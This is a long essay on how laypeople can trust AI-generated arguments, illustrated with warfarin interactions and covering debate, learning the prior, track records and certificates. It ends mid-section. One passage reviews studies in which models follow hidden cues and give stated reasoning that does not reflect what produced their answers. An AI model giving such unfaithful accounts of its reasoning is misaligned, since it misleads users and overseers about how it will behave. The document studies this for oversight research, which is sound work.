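Toulmin thought that logicians had mistaken the standards of one field, mathematics, for the standards of reasoning in general. In *The Uses of Argument* he compares different uses of "cannot". A man cannot lift ten tons unaided, a town hall cannot hold ten thousand people, and a person cannot have a male sister. Each "cannot" rules something out, and Toulmin says that this force is the same in every field. The grounds for ruling it out vary: human muscles, the size of the building, the meaning of "sister". The backing for inference licences varies in the same way. Statutes back the licence in the argument about Harry's nationality and enzyme studies back the one in Argument A, and a person who can assess statutes may be unable to assess enzyme studies.

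Attempts to catalogue the kinds of argument people use give Toulmin some support. Hoffmann and Catrambone discuss the largest catalogue, by Walton, Reed and Macagno. It has sixty schemes, or about a hundred with the sub-schemes, but omits several kinds of ethical argument. Hoffmann and Catrambone doubt that anyone could complete it, because scientific disciplines often have their own forms of argument.

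A formalist can accept all these examples but hold that entailment is the same everywhere and that fields differ only in which general premises they accept. It is hard to see what evidence would decide between the two accounts. Toulmin puts two arguments in the same field when their data and claims are of the same "logical type", but he never says exactly what a type is. Either way, a reader needs knowledge of the field to assess the backing for a licence or the evidence for a general premise.

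The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made the more radical claim that often no premise is missing. His example is "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet." Traditional logic treats this as an enthymeme whose missing premise is that the streets get wet whenever it rains. Sellars held that the inference may be good without that premise because of what "raining", "streets" and "wet" mean. Philosophers call this a material inference. Robert Brandom, who developed the idea, gives the example of inferring from "Pittsburgh is to the west of Philadelphia" that Philadelphia is to the east of Pittsburgh. Somebody who needed an extra premise to make this inference would not understand "west" and "east".

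Brandom then explains formal validity in terms of materially good inference, reversing the usual order. On his account, an inference is formally valid if it is materially good and stays good whatever other words replace its non-logical ones. People must therefore be able to recognise good inferences before they can pick out the ones that are good by form alone. If he is right, formal logic describes one part of a skill that speakers already have, and a proof checker implements only that part.

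Brandom accepts that it is useful to write down the premise about wet streets, whether or not it was there before. A conditional such as "if it rains, the streets will be wet" lets speakers state an inference that they would otherwise just make, and once someone has stated it, others can ask for reasons. He shows why that matters with Michael Dummett's example of "Boche", a hostile word for Germans. Anyone who used the word was committed to inferring that a person was cruel if the person was German. To those speakers the inference was part of the word's meaning and needed no further premise, but it was still a bad inference.

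So the theory of material inference does not excuse leaving an argument unexplained, though it does make the reader's problem look bigger. *Modality and Normativity* attributes to both Sellars and the logician W. V. Quine the observation that what follows from a claim depends on which other claims are available to combine with it. A pharmacist has the background knowledge to infer many things from "the patient has a prescription for rifampicin", including that the patient may have tuberculosis, that hormonal contraceptives may fail, and that the effect on warfarin takes a week or more to build up. A layperson who learns that rifampicin speeds the breakdown of warfarin has gained one of these connections, which is enough to reject Argument B in an ordinary case but probably not enough to recognize an unusual one.

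### Exceptions nobody can list

Like most everyday inferences, Sellars's example is defeasible, which means that it holds only if nothing unusual is the case. For instance, rain doesn't wet a street that runs under a roof. Argument A is defeasible too. The table starts with the argument's two premises, that the patient takes warfarin and has a prescription for fluconazole, and each later row adds one fact to those above it.

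| Fact added | What the doctor should do with the warfarin dose |
|---|---|
| None | Reduce it |
| The fluconazole course ends today, and the clinic cut the warfarin dose when the course began | Raise it again |
| Tomorrow the patient starts metronidazole, another drug that inhibits CYP2C9 | Leave it where it is |
| The patient's INR this morning was 9, and the patient is bleeding | Stop warfarin for now |

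Both original premises stay true throughout, but the right advice changes three times. Classical logic can't reproduce this pattern because it is monotonic, meaning that extra premises never cancel a conclusion. The author would have to write every exception into the rule. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. The author can add "unless the course is ending" and "unless the patient is bleeding", but there is always another possible exception, such as the pharmacy having dispensed the wrong tablets.

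Logicians have known about this for decades and have built non-monotonic logics to deal with it. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, from 1980, a rule has a condition that must be established and another that only has to be consistent with everything known so far. For Argument A, the rule could be:

> If the patient has a prescription for fluconazole, and nothing known rules out that the current warfarin dose was set without it, conclude that the doctor should reduce the dose.

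The program draws the conclusion from the two premises alone and withdraws it when the user enters the fact in the table's second row. This is an improvement, and it answers the charge that formal methods cannot handle exceptions. But the program withdraws a conclusion only if someone has entered the exceptional fact and written rules that connect it to the conclusion. It treats anything nobody mentioned as false. A pharmacist's statement that nothing unusual applies is evidence, because a pharmacist would probably have noticed anything unusual. The same statement from a patient, or from a program that has only what the patient typed, is much weaker evidence.

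Another approach is to use probability, since one number can cover all the exceptions. Suppose that of every 100 patients on warfarin with a prescription for fluconazole, 85 have just started a course, 10 are renewing one and 5 are about to finish, and that only the new starters need a lower dose. The probability that Argument A gives the right advice is then 85%, and nobody has to list the exceptions that make up the other 15%. If the reader learns that the prescription is not new, the probability falls to zero, which accounts for the exception without making any premise false.

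The numbers are hard to get for a particular patient. The 85% is right if the reader knows nothing else about the patient, but a doctor knows the patient's age, kidney function, diet and other drugs. Twenty such facts, each with two possible values, make over a million combinations, most of which appear in no hospital's records. Statisticians reduce the problem by assuming that many facts do not affect one another. Choosing which facts to treat this way takes knowledge of pharmacology, so a layperson could check the arithmetic but not these assumptions.

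Even so, an incomplete list can be useful. Anyone who has seen the table can ask whether the prescription is new, whether other drugs are changing and what the latest INR was, and a patient can answer these questions without knowing about enzymes. If two doctors disagree about Argument A, such a list will often show that they agree about the drugs but have different beliefs about the patient. Walton, Reed and Macagno's catalogue takes this approach, giving a set of critical questions for each scheme. Hoffmann and Catrambone point out that people can reasonably disagree about which questions belong in a set, and they argue that Yu and Zenker's later attempt at a complete list also leaves things out.

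A partial list narrows the dispute. For common drugs it may leave almost nothing to dispute, because millions of patients have already encountered most of the exceptions. But readers can't tell from the list how much it leaves out. In a new field, where a stronger system may be the only one that has noticed an exception, the list may be short only because nobody else has looked.

### Knowledge learned from cases

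The 85% came from counting patients, and much expertise has a similar origin. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on their experiments with debate, Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or computation. The other is to learn from data and generalise, as a doctor does after seeing a thousand similar patients. They think debate suits the first kind of knowledge, because a debater can lay out the steps and the judge can examine whichever one is in dispute.

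They also think that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. An expert's concepts keep the argument short, and the expert may trust those concepts from experience rather than by deriving them from anything simpler. The comments under the report give an example from physics. Someone who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, and that feeling can be good evidence even if they have nothing to show a judge.

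Spelling the argument out takes a lot of work. When the team wrote out honest arguments for the answers to two physics problems, each argument had about thirty parts before it was half finished. To side with the honest debater on a part, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable. Even 99% confidence in each of thirty independent parts gives only 74% confidence in the whole argument.

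A neural network shows the difficulty in a purer form. Imagine that a hospital trains one on the records of 100,000 patients to predict warfarin doses. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by a small amount for each batch of records. Suppose it then recommends 4 mg for a new patient. Several things might serve as the premises for that recommendation:

- The arithmetic. A program can check every multiplication, but this proves only that the network's output is 4 mg, not that 4 mg is the right dose.
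- The records. These are the actual evidence, but nobody can read them all, and a reader who did would still need some way of generalising from them to the new patient.
- A summary, such as "older patients need less". A person can read and question this, but if the network predicts better than the summary does, the summary has left out some of what the network learned.

A short argument may still be possible. Astronomers' records of the planets fill many volumes, and Newton's laws account for nearly all of them in a few lines. Barnes and Christiano themselves find it plausible that much of what a model knows is supported by an argument that a person could follow step by step, though the argument may be very long and the model may have reached its answer another way. How much of a model's knowledge can be compressed is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed.

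*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues) found that language models can sometimes describe a pattern that no single training document states. After training on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones, a model could say that the city was Paris. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) reports that models often fail to make simple deductions from facts they learned in training, but do much better when the same facts are in the prompt. A model that has learned who someone's mother is may be unable to name that woman's child. This suggests that a model's knowledge is not stored as a set of sentences from which it reasons. If so, a user who asks for its premises may get a list that omits much of what produced the answer.

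### Learning the prior

Christiano had already proposed a way to turn knowledge of the second kind into something that people can read. He set it out in *Learning the prior* (2020), and researchers also call it imitative generalisation. The aim is to find a text, Z, that contains the lessons of a dataset too large for anyone to study. In the warfarin case, Z would be a guide to dosing that draws on all 100,000 records. In outline, the method works like this:

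1. People read candidate texts and judge how plausible each one is before seeing any data. A model learns to imitate these judgements.
2. People look at single cases from the dataset and predict the outcome on the assumption that Z is true. A model learns to imitate these predictions too.
3. A search finds the text with the highest total score for plausibility and predictive success.
4. People use the winning text to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a model learns to answer the rest as they would.

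The score in the third step is

> log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where Prior(Z) is the plausibility that people give the text, and the sum runs over every case x in the dataset with its known outcome y. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepted Z would give to that outcome.

Barnes explained the purpose with photographs of dogs. Suppose that every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, and some in the new photographs stand on grass. A network trained in the usual way might learn to label whatever appears above a lot of white pixels a husky, a rule that fails without snow. A text that states this rule and a text that describes a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog predict the training labels equally well, so the sum is the same for both and the first term decides between them. If people find the description of the dog 1,000 times as plausible, its total is higher by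 log 1,000, or about 6.9. The models only imitate people on cases like those they trained on, and the generalisation from snow to grass relies on human judgement.

If the method worked, it would be a strong answer to the view that no list of premises can capture what a system has learned, because Z is such a list. But Z may have to be enormous. It is hard to describe a husky in words to someone who has never seen a dog, and much harder to describe what a network has learned about how proteins fold. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a detailed review of the idea, explains why size is a worse problem for judging Z than for using it. Someone may need only a few relevant pages to make a single prediction, but judging how plausible Z is means taking all of it into account, and a person can read only a small part.

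The people who worked on the proposal soon became more cautious. In a 2021 interview quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, although the direction seemed right. About a year after his original post, Christiano wrote that he had moved away from the idea of a huge text that another model would summarise, and that Z would have to look more like the network itself. In April 2022 Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, said that one likely endpoint was for Z to be just a network's weights. The list of premises would then be a file of numbers, and reading it would require interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. The best predictor also might not use human concepts at all. A network might predict every blood test correctly without any part of it corresponding to "bleeding".

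The wider problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, is how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its users cannot observe. Research on it is still at an early stage. Friedl et al. (2026), for example, set out to state the problem precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are formal drawings of how decisions, events and goals affect one another. A solution would let the hospital find out whether its network expects a patient to bleed, but the doctors might still have to rely on the system's honesty instead of on an argument they could check.

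## The view that the record of the source carries the warrant

The hospital could also stop looking for premises and count how often the network's past recommendations turned out well. Patients already rely on pharmacists in much the same way. They follow advice such as Argument A without knowing how the liver breaks down warfarin, because pharmacists are usually right about drugs. If that is reasonable, a layperson's warrant for the conclusion comes from the record of whoever gave the advice, and the stated reasons add little to it.

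### Trusting people and programs

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from a list of things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. This holds even if the layperson could never carry out the inquiry, assess its results or understand them. Hardwig thinks it would be absurd to call such beliefs irrational. Nobody can hold the evidence for more than a fraction of what a complex society knows, so people would become less rational as their society learned more.

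On Hardwig's account, a patient's grounds for trusting a pharmacist show that the pharmacist knows about drugs, but they are not evidence that the dose is too high. Meeting the pharmacist does not strengthen the case for a lower dose. A chain of people who trust one another must also end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, and that patients should not diagnose themselves even after reading up on the problem. A patient who took this advice would ask a pharmacist instead of working through Argument A.

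Choosing the expert is hard. Hardwig admits that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. Asking other experts helps, but the layperson then relies on a longer chain of experts. Hardwig defines experts by their sustained inquiry rather than by how often they are right, because it is often impossible to say whose view is true. It isn't obvious that training a neural network counts as such an inquiry, and if a system is more expert than anyone available, no better expert can vouch for it. A record of right answers is the natural substitute for a history of inquiry or another expert's word.

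Tyler Burge, writing about computer proofs in 1998, thought that some machines need no such record. His example was the proof of the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a program that worked through 1,834 cases, too many for people to check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko had argued that anyone who accepts the theorem relies on the empirical premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Burge compared the program to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma may use it without first testing their memory, though they should stop if they learn that their memory is failing. Burge held that people may likewise accept the program's result unless they have a reason not to.

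Philosophers since Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century have made a similar case for relying on what other people tell us. *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* points out that if this presumption doesn't depend on evidence that people are reliable, its ground is a priori, or independent of experience. For Burge, then, we can have warrant for believing a source without relying on its good record, though a bad record can take that warrant away.

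Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge about Appel and Haken, whose program automated steps they understood and could have taken themselves. But Duede and Davey deny that Burge's view extends to large language models, because nobody can say how such a model gets from a question to its answer. A language model's answer can give a mathematician inductive grounds for belief, as a reliable instrument does. It can give more if it includes a proof and a transparent proof checker accepts that proof. There is no such checker for advice about warfarin, so a reader of that advice needs evidence that the system is reliable.

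In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out what such evidence might be for computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They allow four kinds of grounds for calling a simulation reliable, of which the record is only one: verification and validation of the program, tests of its robustness, the history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. A weather model implements known physics, so forecasters have reasons to trust it besides its past forecasts. The builders of a language model have no comparable theory of why its answers about drugs should be right, so the case for trusting it depends more on its record.

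### Recommendations that nobody can score

A record needs cases in which somebody eventually found out the right answer. Many questions that people ask AI systems, such as whether a college student would do better with a laptop or a tablet, have no such cases. For these, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing whether a recommendation holds up when the question is changed. They use "warrant" for a property of the recommendation that doesn't depend on who reads it, so "warrant class" is a safer name for what they assign.

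The method covers choices between two options. One model writes variants of the question, and the model under test answers them. A single reversed answer at any tier of tests determines the class. The table applies the method to the question of whether a doctor should lower or raise the warfarin dose for a patient prescribed fluconazole.

| Tier | Variant of the question | Class if the answer reverses | What the class means |
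|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | The same question, repeated | No Warrant | The recommendation lacks support even for the question as asked |
| T1 | The same decision in other words, such as "raise or lower" | No Warrant | As above |
| T2 | A narrower case, such as a patient who is finishing the course | Conditional Warrant | It has support as asked, but not in every reasonable narrower case |
| T3 | A broader or neighbouring case, such as any antifungal drug | Basic Warrant | It has support in every reasonable narrower case, but not in every reasonable extension |

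A recommendation that never reverses gets Strong Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "support" and "reasonable" undefined.

The test of the method covered 100 questions about everyday and professional decisions and used seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family. Each question had ten repetitions at T0, about four variants at T1 and eight each at T2 and T3. GPT-5.6 Sol received No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, received No Warrant on 81 and Strong Warrant on 15.

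With no right answers to compare against, Vardi and Sedoc compared the classes with human agreement. About 21 people answered each question, and its consensus score was

> |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers who chose each option. The score is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. The median was 0.67, or five people to one. Questions with higher warrant classes tended to have more consensus. The rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models, and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is not distinguishable from zero. Most of this came from the repeated, reworded and narrower questions. The T3 variants added no statistically significant information for any model.

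The classes also differ from a model's stated confidence. One question was whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence but changed their answers when Vardi and Sedoc repeated or reworded the question.

Consensus among laypeople is weak evidence of truth, though, since a crowd could easily agree on the wrong advice about rifampicin. A second set of 40 questions is more informative, because specialists wrote or reviewed them and assigned each a class in advance. The models matched the specialists' class on 30% to 60% of these questions, compared with 25% for giving every question the same class. More impressively, on the questions where the specialists preferred an option, every model answer that earned more than No Warrant recommended that option.

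That is encouraging, but the tests measure only whether a model is consistent. Suppose a model encodes the false claim that rifampicin slows the breakdown of warfarin. It would probably recommend a lower dose however the question was phrased, so Argument B would receive a high class. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a model's behaviour may not track the support a recommendation has, and that testing too few variants can make the class too high but never too low. The method is more useful for Argument A. If the recommendation reversed for patients who are finishing their fluconazole, a layperson would have a question to ask the doctor without needing to know anything about enzymes.

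### No verdict without a certificate

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, argues that even an excellent record is not enough in matters of public consequence. Reliability is a property of a whole class of answers, so it gives someone who wants to challenge one answer nothing specific to dispute. A journalist who makes an accusation can be sued or made to print a correction, but a chatbot's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly answerable for it. Jülich therefore proposes that an AI system should assert or deny a claim in such matters only if it can produce a certificate, a set of grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it should answer "Undetermined".

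His example is a fictional cabinet secretary suspected of corruption over oil leases. The declared standard requires that the secretary awarded a lease on favourable terms, received a benefit worth at least $500,000, and gave the terms in exchange for the benefit. At first, partial records put the benefit between $300,000 and $800,000 and no institution has found an exchange, so the chatbot answers "Undetermined". Later, a congressional committee finds that the secretary gave the terms in exchange for the payments, and subpoenaed documents put the benefit between $760,000 and $840,000. The chatbot may now assert that the secretary's conduct met the standard. A citizen who accepts all this can still ask who chose the $500,000 threshold and why.

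Jülich also shows that the third answer is hard to avoid. Suppose a system answers yes or no to every question in its scope, within fixed resources, and always has a valid certificate. Anyone could then settle any of those questions by running the system and picking out the certificate. So if no procedure can settle them all, a system that always gives a verdict must sometimes give one without a valid certificate. A designer must therefore let the system issue uncertified verdicts, treat a lack of proof as disproof, drop the difficult questions from its scope, or sometimes abstain. Jülich prefers abstention.

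Readers of the certificate in the example still have to trust a source. The hardest part of the accusation, that the payments were in exchange for the leases, depends on the committee's finding, and most citizens are in no better position to repeat the committee's work than Hardwig was to check relativity. But they can see from the certificate whom they are trusting and for which part of the claim. A certificate for Argument A might cite UC San Diego's dosing guide, and it would have to establish that the patient is starting an extended course, since the guide gives different advice for a single dose.

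### When a check goes out of date

Grounds that were good when somebody checked them can stop applying. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) starts with the example of a woman whose AI agent is helping her renew her passport. The agent checks the draft application and stores a message that the draft has passed. She then edits a required field. The message is still in the agent's context and is still true of the old draft, but the agent would be wrong to rely on it to submit the new one.

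They define when a system may rely on a claim in a message. In outline, a claim is reliable if:

- the message actually asserts it;
- the messages the system is working from support that message and not its negation;
- accepted knowledge of the domain supports the claim and not its negation;
- the sources support the item that the message refers to, and that item supports this particular claim.

Before acting, the system must also check that its evidence is current and that it is authorized to make the change. Alglave and Cousot's example includes a faulty rule for inferring from checks on the first draft that the second draft is ready. The agent's own messages support this conclusion, but the domain knowledge and the sources do not, so it does not meet the definition.

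They also prove a result about guards, programs that allow or block an action based on what they can observe. A sound guard may allow an action only if it would be acceptable in every situation that fits the observations. Take two patients on warfarin with prescriptions for fluconazole, one starting a course and one renewing it. A guard with access only to the prescriptions must block a dose reduction for both. If it can also check whether the prescription is new, it can allow the reduction for the patient starting fluconazole. This handles the undercutting defeater that made Argument A so hard to check, because the guard can't allow the reduction without the observation that would reveal the defeater.

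But someone has to supply the list of possible situations, the domain knowledge, and the rules about which sources support which claims. Alglave and Cousot say explicitly that their framework does not verify these inputs. If the accepted knowledge wrongly included "rifampicin inhibits CYP2C9", Argument B could pass. The definition is useful mainly because it separates what a program can check from what a user has to accept from someone else.

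A track record can go out of date in the same way as the passport check. It covers a particular version of a system answering particular questions, and the developer may since have changed the system or users may have started asking about something else.

### Ninety-five right answers out of a hundred

Suppose a hospital's AI system has advised on 100 drug combinations for which pharmacists could establish the right answer, and it was right in 95. If the next case is a random draw from the same population, the best estimate is that the system has about a 95% chance of being right. With only 100 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 89% to 98%. A layperson who knows this record has good grounds for following the next recommendation, and better grounds than their own opinion of the system's argument would give them.

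The average may conceal a lot, however. Suppose the 100 cases divide like this:

| Kind of case | Checked | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common combinations | 80 | 79 | 99% | 93% to 100% |
| Rare combinations | 20 | 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Combinations with no established answer | 0 | – | Unknown | None |

The second row applies to a patient with a rare combination, and there the system was wrong one time in five. The third row applies to a patient whose second drug came onto the market last month, and the 95 right answers don't limit how often the system could be wrong there. If 30 of every 100 questions are of that kind, and the system is right on 95% of the other 70, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%.

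There is also reason to expect the unknown figure to be lower than the others. Pharmacists could check the 100 cases because somebody had already worked out the answers, and many of those answers were probably in the system's training data. When a question has no established answer, the system can't just repeat what it has read, and developers could not have corrected its answer in training.

The hospital can extend the record to some open questions by writing down the system's answers now and scoring them later. For example, a blood test next week will often show whether the advice about the new drug was good. A record on questions that were open when the system answered them is much better evidence, but it doesn't help with questions that nobody will ever settle or with decisions that cannot wait.

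The other way to extend the record is to find out how the system reaches its answers. If it works from the enzyme CYP2C9, a question about a new drug with a known effect on that enzyme is similar to those it has already answered. If it has only learned that antifungals go with lower warfarin doses, it will be right about fluconazole and wrong about griseofulvin, an older antifungal that can weaken warfarin's effect. The easiest way to find out would be to read the reasons the system gives, provided they are the reasons it used.

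### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Researchers call a stated chain of reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Two papers from 2023 found that stated reasoning is often unfaithful. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 misleading cues, for example by arranging the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "A". The models' answers shifted towards those the cues favoured, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible explanations that hardly ever mentioned the cues. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of reasoning short or inserted mistakes into them to see whether the answer changed. If it stays the same, the reasoning probably did not produce it. How often the answer stayed the same varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks the reasoning of larger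 models was less faithful.

Those models answered at once unless a user asked them to reason first. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old. This is also a hard test of faithfulness, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. The written steps are more likely to affect the answer on a problem that takes pages of working.

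Providers increasingly encrypt the reasoning of newer models, and the summaries users get instead can misrepresent it (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, 2026).

Henselmans and colleagues compared the reasoning that models write before a verdict with the justification they then give the reader. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified each text's argument scheme, using Walton, Reed and Macagno's catalogue, and adapted the scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. The model that wrote the text answered these questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. In 89.6% of cases, the two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed.

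All eight models that Henselmans and colleagues could compare defended their reasoning better than their justifications. They could not make the comparison for GPT-5.4, which returns its reasoning in encrypted form. But the differences are tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average advantage on individual questions ranged from 0.008 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.032 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Henselmans and colleagues also could not rule out that the set-up contributed to the gap, because a model defending its reasoning could see both texts, while a model defending its justification could see only the justification.

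Their comparison of argument schemes bears more directly on faithfulness. The justification used a different scheme from the reasoning in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and about 16% of the justifications, so a reader who saw only the justifications would overestimate how often the models had reasoned that way. A single model did all the classifying, so some of the mismatches may come from its inconsistency, but random inconsistency would not obviously double the share of one scheme.

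None of this shows that the earlier text produced the verdict, either. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that text was only the provider's summary of the model's reasoning. A model that answers questions well may also be good at defending whatever text is in its context, which is a worry about persuasive systems in general.

### Judging the argument and predicting the system

How much unfaithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants the justification for. A pharmacist who reads that fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9 can judge whether that supports a lower dose of warfarin, even if the system really got its answer from a crude association with antifungals. Similarly, a correct proof of the Navier–Stokes result would settle the question even if the model had found the answer some other way.

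The system's explanation can mislead a reader who wants to know what the system will do next time. If the system used the crude association, its sentence about the enzyme gives the wrong prediction for griseofulvin. The pharmacist can approve the advice about fluconazole and still be wrong to rely on the system for the next antifungal.

Unfaithful explanations harm laypeople more than they harm experts. Laypeople can't judge the argument, so they rely on the system's record. How far that record extends to new cases depends on how the system reaches its answers, and an unfaithful explanation misleads them about this.

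The hospital could get evidence that doesn't depend on the explanations by testing the system on drugs for which the stated rule and a cruder rule give different answers, such as griseofulvin and other exceptions to the usual pattern. Success on many of these would be evidence that the system will handle the next unfamiliar drug. But somebody has to think of the cruder rule first, and a person who had never heard of griseofulvin would not know to include that drug.

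## The view that surviving an opponent's challenge gives warrant

An opponent who had heard of griseofulvin could bring it up. Debate relies on a second system, as capable as the first, that wins by finding such objections. An argument that survives this challenge is supposed to give the judge warrant.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a debate in which two AI systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself. The debates are meant to reward honest answers during training, so users of the finished system might see only an answer.

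In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate just before Bob's reply would have chosen Alaska by mistake. Irving and colleagues therefore end a debate when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

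### One path through a tree

Suppose Alice defends Argument B, which concludes that a patient on warfarin who is prescribed rifampicin needs a lower warfarin dose, and Bob says the dose should go up. Alice divides her claim into three subclaims: rifampicin inhibits CYP2C9, inhibiting this enzyme leaves more warfarin in the body, and nothing else about the patient changes the advice. Bob disputes the first. Alice has to support it with something more specific, Bob disputes part of that, and eventually they disagree about whether the drug label lists rifampicin as an inhibitor or an inducer. The judge checks the label and rules against Alice because it lists rifampicin as an inducer.

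All the possible exchanges between two debaters form a tree, with a branch for every statement either could make. With ten possible statements at each turn, a debate of ten statements could go ten billion ways. The whole tree is the full reason for the right answer, but nobody could read it. Irving and colleagues argue that a single path is still evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose it. They compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play one game of Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

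The judge of the warfarin debate has learned one fact about a label. The judge doesn't need to understand Alice's other two subclaims, because Bob would have disputed one of those instead if it had been easier to refute. A debater who switches from one line of argument to another loses, which keeps the debate to a single path.

Debate can also deal with exceptions that nobody can list. Alice doesn't have to write every exception into her rule, because Bob only has to raise the one that applies. In the earlier example, Argument A was right for 85 of every 100 patients. Suppose that Bob exposes the problem in 90% of the cases where the advice is wrong, and that the judge never accepts an exception he has made up. In 100 debates, Argument A then survives in all 85 cases where it is right and in an average of 1.5 of the 15 where it is wrong, so an argument that survives has about a 98% chance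 of being right. If Bob exposes only 10% of the problems, that chance is about 86%, barely above the 85% without debate.

Developers could estimate Bob's success rate by giving him arguments that have exceptions and counting how many he finds, but they can only test him on exceptions that somebody already knows about. A judge who knows no pharmacology may well believe an invented exception.

### A judge who can only add and test one number

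The theory of debate starts with problems where the judge can't be fooled about the last step. Suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are actually six. Bob asks her to divide the range in half and say how many primes each half contains, then disputes her count for one half. They repeat this until a single number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | What Bob disputes |
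|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 up to 8, and 3 after that | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 up to 12, and 2 after that | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 up to 14, and 1 after that | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's figures add up at each stage, and then that 15 is 3 times 5. Alice can't hide a wrong total, because the count for at least one half must then be wrong too. If she had said six, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. For the numbers up to a million, the debate takes 20 divisions instead of four, but the judge still tests only one number.

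The judge depends heavily on Bob. An opponent who chose a half at random each time would have a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the number 15. If there were a single false entry among a million numbers, the chance of reaching it would be about one in a million.

To generalise the example, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes is at most a fixed power of the length of the question. Such an algorithm can solve the problems in the class P by itself. If somebody hands it a proposed solution to check, it can deal with the larger class NP. With debaters, Alice should win on question q if

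> there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, Bob chooses the others, and H outputs 1 to decide for Alice. She needs an opening statement for which she will have a good answer to whatever Bob replies. If the debaters can make polynomially many statements, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most computer scientists believe that it is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

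This striking result doesn't establish that debate works with real judges and debaters. The theorem is that a suitable judge exists for each problem in PSPACE. But a hospital can't choose an algorithm that identifies exactly which final statements about drugs are true. It has to use the people it has. The theorem also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Real debaters might know that an argument is false and still be unable to find the false step. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies only. For real debates, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

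### How much the judge has to read

People's time is expensive, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to look at. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the question and the debate together, to decide correctly. It can be very small. Take a problem that a circuit can solve, where a circuit is a network of gates that each turn two bits into one:

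1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob either accepts this or gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
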